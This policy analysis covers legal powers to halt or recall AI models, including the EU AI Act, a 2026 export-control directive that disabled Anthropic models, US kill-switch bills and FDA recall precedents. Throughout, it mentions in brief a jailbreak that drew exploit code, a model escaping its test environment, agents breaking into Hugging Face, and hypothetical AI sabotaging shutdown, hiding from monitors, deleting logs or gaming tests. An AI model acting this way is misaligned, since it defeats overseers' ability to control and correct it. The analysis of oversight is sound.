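The FDA listed 1,247 AI-enabled devices on August 28, 2025, up from fewer than 700 in 2023, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). Many analyse medical images. The usual recall rules apply to them, but a software recall may involve only an update.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). In 109 of the recalls the problem was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and in 44 the device had slowed down or stopped working. The number of separate faults was probably smaller, because the study counted a recall once for every device it covered.

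Companies began 79 of the recalls (43%) within a year of the FDA clearing the device. That is about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, 510(k), which does not require a new trial in patients. Among recalled devices, those with no reported clinical testing averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about 2 for tested devices. After adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, devices with no reported testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

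Companies that test their devices may also be more careful in other ways, so this does not prove that testing prevents recalls. The study also excludes faults that companies fixed through routine software updates without calling them recalls. When the study ended, 108 of the recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years, though GAO's findings suggest that the FDA caused some of the delay.

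### The EU AI Act

Article 79 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers AI systems that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If a national regulator investigates such a system and finds that it breaks the Act's rules, the regulator must tell the company to fix the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the regulator can ban or restrict the system in that country, or withdraw or recall it. Other EU countries must then take similar action unless one of them or the European Commission, the EU's executive, objects within three months.

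Article 93 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission can ask a company to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are much stronger than an FDA recall request, because a company that refuses one risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding.

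Companies normally get at least 10 working days to respond before a decision under either article, but officials can act first in an emergency and hear the company afterwards.

Both powers took effect on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028, but not these enforcement powers. The powers are only four months old, and no withdrawal or recall under either article is widely known.

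### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The United States has no statute written to let officials halt an AI model. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 2 President Trump signed an order on AI security, *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

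The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing new models, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They also had to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and decide what score would make a model a "covered frontier model".

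Under the framework, a company can give the government up to 30 days to examine a covered model before sharing it with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The delay before public release can exceed 30 days, because the partners usually get the model first.

The order says it is not intended to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause only prevents officials from treating the section it appears in as authority for a licensing system. They can still restrict a model under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

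### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government directive applying export controls to both models. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports that the directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled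 both models for everyone.

Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, discussed the "unprecedented" controls three days later in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The main export control statute exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs agency hearings and court review. Anthropic therefore had no right under that act to a hearing before or after the directive. Anthropic said the directive cited national security but gave no specifics.

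Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the dispute. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models.

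If Anthropic's tests were sound, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others with access to the Amazon report could check the result. The tests do not rule out a more serious jailbreak, and officials may have worried that one successful attempt would lead to others.

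Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

The government relaxed the controls in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but its letter mentioned no change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Benno Kass, a department spokesman, said officials had worked to keep America's lead in AI while protecting its security. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access the next day, 19 days after the directive.

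Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued earlier work with the government, so they were not all responses to the directive.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day the Commerce Department partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. It offered them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to do so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the models to everyone. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

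OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic received an order. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the difference means little. He writes that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together amount to one because every AI company now knows what the government can do to a model.

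The timing supports Conner, since OpenAI limited its release two weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw its models. But OpenAI might have agreed anyway, to stay on good terms with a government that is also a customer. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He mainly objects that officials can use this power in secret, and so could use it to favour political allies or punish critics. The Defense Department and Anthropic were already in court over the department's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

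The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but was still keeping it secret in October. That month, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the website Lawfare, noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Other critics worried about the economic effects. Stratfor, a geopolitical forecasting firm, warned in its assessment *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that restricting American models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing ones.

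Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, questioned whether models should be checked just before release. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she said that testers holding up a launch would be under pressure to rush. A model can also do harm before its release if employees misuse it or an adversary steals it. Toner suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every three months, whether or not a release was planned.

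### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027.

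Neither law gives state officials the power to order a company to stop training, running or selling a model because it is dangerous. Officials could still ask a court for an injunction under more general laws, such as consumer protection laws. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

### Two bills with emergency powers

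Two House bills from July 2026 would let the federal government halt an AI model in an emergency. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Neither had become law by early December.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
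| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Who decides | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Hearing | Afterwards: the company has 48 hours to object, and the government has 5 days to answer | Before the first order unless the danger is too urgent, with an expedited hearing afterwards |
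| Duration | No limit given | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Systems covered | Those that took over $100 million of computing to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Maximum civil penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day for each violation |

The Kill Switch Act lists four kinds of covered incident:

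1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
2. unintended behaviour by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
3. concealment by a system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

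None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. This exception could cause disputes if a system escapes from a test. Roll Call (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of its testing environment the week before Lieu introduced the bill.

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon, escaping human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

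These definitions would lead to different results if a company discovered before release that its model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The Commerce Secretary could stop the release under the FRONTIER Act, but the Homeland Security Secretary could not under the Kill Switch Act, because no covered incident would have happened. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the emergency power in the bill.

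Suppose a customer-service system deletes part of its activity log to hide a mistake from its monitoring software, and nobody is hurt. That could be a covered incident, though far short of a catastrophic risk, and any order would have to be proportionate.

The FRONTIER Act would cover more of an AI company's activities than the Kill Switch Act. The Commerce Department could restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release, and an order would normally extend to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the halted model's output. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that make a system available to others, so it probably wouldn't apply to a model that a company used only internally. It would, however, require the companies it covers to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down, even if no emergency ever arose.

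An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would start out as provisional, and the Commerce Secretary could issue it on a preliminary judgment that the risk existed. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and Commerce would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the department would have to show the company the information it had relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supported the order.

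The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at the latest. To continue the halt, the Commerce Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings and renew it at least every 90 days, based on the facts at that time. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed an order could face up to ten years in prison.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed, except to hear a constitutional claim. They could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary and capricious, the standard Judge Corcoran applied to the phenformin suspension. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

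The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only lawful way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they may have done in June. They might still be able to cite a different reason, such as keeping advanced technology from a foreign rival.

A separate section would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Disclosure and incident reporting are central to the California and New York laws, so those laws would be at risk if the section also applied to existing requirements.

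### Amodei's proposals and their critics

On June 10, two days before the Commerce Department issued its directive against Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing of AI models by outside experts in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described his ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. The directive used a similar power, but without the published rules and independent tests that Amodei wanted.

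In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extended the proposal from releasing models to training them. He outlined a law with five elements:

- risk assessments;
- testing and audits;
- independent evaluators working inside AI companies;
- limits on how quickly AI can be used to build more powerful AI;
- measures to control the overall pace of development.

The government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. He considers it impractical and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

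David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes companies shaping regulation to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals. In October, Sacks had objected more specifically to a bill that he said Anthropic had written, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Sacks thought some of its ideas were reasonable for the leading companies but predicted that the bill's threshold would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley, including start-ups.

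Sacks has a point about the threshold, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed limit will cover more companies over time. But a limit that is too high can miss dangerous models, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. Anthropic would have to obey any such law, which weakens the charge of self-interest. It doesn't disprove the charge, because a large company can afford to comply more easily than a small one.

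A halt order could also be challenged on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as speech. He argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine National Review, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. That description is too broad, because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call for a slowdown in the September essay that preceded the November plan. Both July bills will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, which leaves little time to act on them.

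## What the FDA's record implies for AI halt powers

Most AI models, unlike drugs, need no licence before they go on sale, so a government that wants to stop one has no approval to suspend. Researchers who recommend the FDA as a template for regulating AI have mostly wanted to require approval before release. The FDA's record of removing products is relevant to the narrower question of how a power to halt a model should work once the model is running.

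### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

Calls for an AI regulator like the FDA multiplied in 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, proposed one at a congressional hearing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) pointed to the FDA's power to inspect companies at will and its history of enforcing penalties. *Certified Safe* (2024) urged governments to seriously consider approval for the most advanced models. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules, comparing AI with pharmaceuticals, cars and aviation (Quartz, 2026).

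Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, were more doubtful. They wrote that approval works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, usually a molecule, and the company responsible for it. The regulator can also see that tests are taking place, knows which injuries to look for, and can usually detect unapproved sales. AI meets these conditions poorly. Developers and customers can modify a model after release, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product, and there is no established way to measure its worst risks. Carpenter and Ezell thought the conditions for approval might not exist yet but could develop as testing improved.

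Their account of the FDA's origins gives some support to starting with a halt power. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, and review before sale came only in the 1930s. (Vaccines already had a form of licensing from 1902.)

Later writers disagree about how much of the FDA to copy. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval system's formal procedures would protect developers sufficiently, even if the First Amendment covers AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large AI developers as companies instead of regulating each product. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices the strongest on accountability of several AI governance systems, partly because the agency can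 order recalls. That rating reflects the FDA's legal powers more than its use of them, because the agency has not ordered a device recall since 1992.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, uses a drug analogy in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Leviathan Waking* (2026) to illustrate the lack of AI licensing. He imagines a country with a large drug industry and no FDA, where a company develops a drug that cures a major cancer at one dose and kills at a slightly higher one. The government offers a voluntary safety review, but the company releases the drug without it. Officials in that position have to find some other law or rely on persuasion.

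Scholars have argued that refusing a regulator must have serious consequences, that officials must be able to prove the danger, and that officials may abuse emergency powers. The lessons about deadlines, senior decision-makers, partial halts and retrieval deserve more caution because they are extrapolations from the FDA's cases, and none of these scholars draws them.

### One refusal under the drug, device and food rules

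Suppose a company runs Quillon, a fictional AI model, on its own servers, and customers use it over the internet. Government testers find that a simple trick makes Quillon write working code for attacking the control systems of water-treatment plants. Nobody has used the trick in an attack. The regulator asks the company to switch Quillon off until it fixes the flaw. The company refuses because it expects to have a filter ready in two weeks and thinks few people know the trick.

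Suppose also that Congress has copied the FDA's rules into a law on AI. The table shows how soon the regulator could stop Quillon under each version.

| Rules copied | Earliest halt | How it could take longer | Likeliest point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Monday | The Secretary takes 94 days to decide, as with phenformin | The Secretary does not act |
| Devices | Monday, if the evidence is ready | Existing customers keep using Quillon for up to 25 more working days | The regulator cannot show that serious harm is more likely than not |
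| Food | Tuesday | The regulator asks repeatedly without sending a formal notice | Quillon has not broken any defined safety standard |

The drug rules are the fastest on paper because the Secretary can act before holding a hearing. But the Secretary has no deadline for deciding. If the Secretary declined, the regulator would have to use the ordinary procedure, which took 558 days for phenformin.

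Under the device rules, the regulator could order the company to stop distributing Quillon immediately and to warn its customers to stop using it. If "distribution" included letting Quillon answer existing customers' questions, this first order would switch Quillon off. If it covered only new sales, existing customers could ignore the warning until the regulator ordered a full recall.

The food rules begin with a formal notice. Triangle, the kratom company, received its notice on a Friday and an order to stop distribution the next day. Kasel, the pet treat company, had two business days to answer its notice, and the same deadline would give Quillon's maker until Wednesday. But ordering a food recall also requires a finding that the food is adulterated or lacks an allergen label. AI law would need an equivalent standard, such as a rule that a model must resist known tricks for getting it to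 produce attack code.

The FRONTIER Act, one of the two emergency-power bills from July 2026, carries the opposite risk, that a halt could end too soon. Under the bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), the Commerce Secretary could stop Quillon with a provisional order that took effect when the company received it. The company could wait 10 days before requesting a hearing, and the Secretary could take another 30 to decide. That would leave five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed on day 45. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the company could switch Quillon back on, and the Secretary could not issue another provisional order unless the facts had materially changed. Under the device rules, an order stays in force even if the FDA misses its deadline.

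### Deadlines after a refusal

If the FDA's experience is a guide, officials will use an AI halt power mainly by asking companies to act. A halt law should therefore specify what happens if a company refuses, and how soon. Kasel resisted for months but agreed to a full recall within six days of receiving a notice with a deadline. California Dairies, which is not known to have received such a notice, still had not recalled all its affected milk powder after six months.

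A regulator required to act once it finds a danger could avoid that duty by not making the finding, as the FDA does with devices. A deadline that began when the company refused to halt would be harder to avoid. For example, the regulator might have three days to issue an order or publish its reasons for not doing so.

Such a deadline could push a regulator to bring weak cases or discourage it from making requests at all. It would also be useless if the regulator lacked enough staff to meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that, under a proposed framework that would let a developer release its model if government testers missed their deadline, the testers would need enough people and tools to keep up with every release. The FDA has struggled with staffing for years. GAO found that it lacked staff to oversee device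 recalls, a finding FDA Law Blog called unsurprising.

An AI regulator would have the advantage of overseeing fewer companies than the FDA. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five leading developers, while the FDA deals with thousands of companies. But the FRONTIER Act would give its new regulator no money and no power to demand documents, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary cross-posted from the Canary Institute. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the same weakness.

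People who believe in deterrence, as Ayres and Braithwaite did, would not worry if the government seldom issued orders. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, soon after the order against Anthropic, is consistent with their view but does not prove it.

Other writers think AI could cause harm too quickly for requests to work. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported the attack five days before OpenAI did, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. For those five days, a regulator relying on OpenAI's reports would not have known whom to ask. A cyberattack can do most of its damage in hours, whereas phenformin killed about two people a day at the highest estimate, so one more day of negotiation did limited harm.

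These views are compatible because they concern different dangers. A request with a short deadline suits a flaw like Quillon's, which testers found before anyone exploited it, but it cannot stop an attack already under way. For that, developers need monitoring and shutdown systems that work without waiting for the government. The AI Kill Switch Act's requirement that companies maintain the technical means to shut down their systems would therefore help when an emergency order would come too late.

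### The cost of refusing

Drug companies have a strong reason to cooperate with the FDA even when it cannot order a recall. Carpenter and Ezell explain that these companies earn more from new products than old ones, partly because patents expire. A profitable company still needs the FDA to approve its next drug, and a good reputation can make approval more likely and faster. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI companies lack a comparable incentive and often treat fines as part of their budget.

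A company whose model earned more than $10 million a day could disobey a halt order, pay the FRONTIER Act's proposed maximum fine for a single continuing violation, and still make money. The threat of up to ten years in prison would be harder to ignore, but it applies to breaking an order, not to refusing a request to halt.

Complying with a halt may also cost an AI company more than most drug makers. Ball, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), argues that an advanced model earns its best margins in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts five months, a 45-day halt would take 30% of it. In the compliance model used earlier for Ordavil, this adds most to the cost of complying just after launch, when the regulator knows least about how people are using the AI model.

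However, the largest AI companies have other reasons to cooperate. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block Mythos, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored its request. The government's leverage was the threat of worsening an already poor relationship. Many leading developers also have government contracts, and the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) suggests that officials could use those contracts to impose conditions. It warns that this would leave companies unsure how far the government's influence extended.

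AI Now therefore seems to have underestimated the pressure on the biggest companies. Its argument applies better to small or foreign developers, which may need nothing from the US government, much like the kratom seller that defied the FDA.

Liability could fill part of the gap, but Carpenter and Ezell note that the legal and professional institutions that discipline the use of medicines are still at an early stage for AI. Congress could make a company that refuses a formal request automatically liable for any later harm from the flaw. This would give even a small company a reason to comply, if it had enough money or insurance to pay a claim. But it would also penalize justified refusals. Sarepta had a reasonable case when it refused to stop supplying Elevidys to patients who could walk, and the FDA lifted that part of the pause within days. A company should be able to get a quick hearing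 on the request before the extra liability begins.

### A danger that officials can prove

Califano could defend the phenformin suspension with a rough estimate of the death rate, but officials who fear an AI catastrophe may have no past cases to count.

Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two versions of this problem. In the first, which they take from the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. In the second, they cannot even list the events. Tests help only partly, because testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the greatest obstacle to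 copying the FDA.

Carpenter has since worked on ways around it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose generating detailed catastrophe scenarios and then estimating the harm from each. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, point to a working example from terrorism insurance. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. In an earlier exercise, estimated losses from an attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion. The wider insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

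A similar exercise for AI would help officials decide which dangers deserve the most attention, but it would not be enough to justify a halt order. The insurers estimate how much an attack would cost if it happened, while a test such as "reasonable probability" also depends on how likely the attack is.

Food law offers a more practical approach. The FDA acted against Kasel because it had found *Salmonella* in the treats, though it knew of no human illness. An AI law could similarly rely on a measurable condition, such as a model giving working attack code in more than a stated share of tests. Quillon would meet that condition even though nobody had attacked a water plant. The regulator would still have to explain why the result made serious harm likely, but it would not have to predict how many people would die.

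A measurable condition can also miss the danger. The first approved test for DES was not sensitive enough to detect residue in beef. An AI company could train its model to pass a known test without making the model safer. Regulators would have to change the tests often and keep some secret, which would make it harder for companies to know what the law required.

The FRONTIER Act's definition counts help with making a cyber weapon only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Quillon's maker could answer that other models write the same code, much as Anthropic did after the Amazon researchers' report. If that were true, halting Quillon alone would protect few people. But if several companies released equally dangerous models, each could point to the others, and the government might be unable to halt any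 of them. It would be better to let officials act against all similar models together.

### Senior officials and emergency decisions

The Secretary has used the drug suspension power once since 1962, and the FDA Commissioner has ordered one food recall since 2011. Heads of the agency's product centres have been able to order device recalls, and there have been four since 1990. One centre head also suspended the licence of Ixchiq, a chikungunya vaccine.

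Giving the decision to a more senior official may make action rarer, but the FDA's record is weak evidence for this. Less senior officials can issue device orders, yet all four orders came in the first two years or so, with none in the more than three decades since. Heckler also followed staff advice when she refused to suspend phenylbutazone. The work of preparing a case probably matters more than the rank of the person who signs the order.

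Requiring a senior official to make the decision has a clearer benefit for AI, because halting a widely used model could disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices at once. A Cabinet secretary has to answer to Congress and the public for that decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that official. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a copy of any order within three days.

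Congress could get both speed and accountability by dividing the decision between a technical official and the Secretary. The official might be able to halt a model for 72 hours, after which the halt would end unless the Secretary confirmed it. Quillon could then go offline on Monday, even if the Secretary needed until Thursday to study the evidence. Companies might reasonably object that they could permanently lose customers in three days offline, so the law would need to prevent officials from ordering consecutive short halts.

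### Partial halts and phase-outs

The FDA and its parent department have often made a drastic step more acceptable by limiting it. For example, phenformin was phased out over 90 days, and CryoLife could still release tissue for urgent cases. If officials can't limit a halt, they may decide not to order one.

The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the Secretary restrict a model for particular people, purposes or means of access, or only while it lacked a specified safeguard. An order against Quillon might block work on industrial control systems while letting a hospital continue to summarize patients' notes. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the company met them. If the company applied for release, the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

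A partial halt works only if the company can separate what the order restricts from what it allows. In June 2026 Anthropic could not separate American from foreign users, as the government required, so it switched its models off for everyone. Officials should ask the company which restrictions it can enforce before choosing one, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

Phase-outs carry a greater risk for AI than for drugs. The delay in withdrawing phenformin probably led to deaths, but announcing it did not make the drug more dangerous. Announcing that Quillon would go offline in 90 days could encourage attackers to find the trick and use it before then. The company would have to disable the dangerous function immediately. It could safely give only customers using the rest of the model time to switch.

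Making a halt power easy to use also carries a risk. Officials might impose a narrow restriction on evidence that would never justify a full halt, then leave it in place because few people complain. The requirement to renew a final order every 90 days, with a new finding each time, helps protect against this.

### Copies beyond the company's control

Quillon is easy to halt because its maker runs every copy. Some developers instead publish a model's weights. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the developer cannot switch it off.

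Recalls of physical products are often incomplete too, but each faulty device a company recovers is one fewer that can hurt a patient. A single remaining copy of a model's weights, however, can be used to make any number of new ones, so deleting 99% of the copies might achieve very little. A warning, the FDA's usual alternative when it cannot retrieve a device, would help careful users but would not stop someone who wanted the attack code.

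An order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knowingly acted with them. It would probably not cover a stranger who had downloaded the weights and worked alone. Carpenter and Ezell add that someone could steal weights before release, which raises the question of whether regulators should control some training as well as sales.

Retrieving published copies may matter less for the largest models, because running them takes expensive hardware. Many people use these models through hosting companies even when the models are published, and the government could order those companies to remove them. This would stop much casual misuse, but not misuse by a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group. Developers also keep finding ways to get similar abilities from smaller models.

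A halt power therefore cannot replace a decision before release when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. The argument for FDA-style approval is strongest here, despite the difficulties Carpenter and Ezell describe, because a regulator that waits for evidence of harm cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### Political misuse

A power that lets officials act quickly on uncertain evidence can also help them punish a company they dislike. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed but thinks the administration's methods may be worse. An approval system set up by Congress would require regulators to give public reasons and technical grounds, and would let companies appeal. In Londoño's account, Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately over a decision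 based on verbal evidence.

Londoño also predicts that companies that refuse "pseudo-voluntary" tests will probably face retaliation. The June directive alone is weak evidence for that, because officials may have believed the jailbreak was dangerous. But outsiders cannot judge officials' motives without seeing their reasons, which is a good argument for requiring officials to disclose them. The Institute for Law & AI similarly says that using powers not designed for advanced AI, with no due process for the company, is a serious problem that Congress should fix as soon as possible.

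Disclosure can help, as it did in the phenformin case, where Califano set out five criteria and an estimate of deaths that the drug's supporters could challenge in court within weeks. However, formal rules don't fully protect against political influence. Londoño says the FDA can itself order extra reviews of a drug for political reasons, and both sides of the mifepristone dispute have pressed the agency to change its rules.

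The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. A provisional halt could therefore begin and end without being published, at a stage when the courts could do little to review it. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the Secretary to publish provisional orders too, with sensitive technical details removed.

A law that lists every permitted reason for a halt may leave out a danger nobody foresaw, and officials may then stretch an unrelated law to deal with it. The imminent-hazard clause for drugs avoids this problem by leaving "imminent hazard" undefined. That has worked tolerably well for drugs, perhaps because the Secretary has used the power only once and a court examined the decision.

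Officials can also favour a company by letting its dangerous model keep running. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that nothing in the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to act on a report of danger, and a company that benefits from inaction will not ask for a hearing. With drugs, outsiders could challenge inaction by petition. The Health Research Group's petition led to the phenformin suspension, and when Heckler refused the group's petition against phenylbutazone, she gave figures that others could check. An AI law could give outsiders the same right to petition, with a deadline for a written answer.
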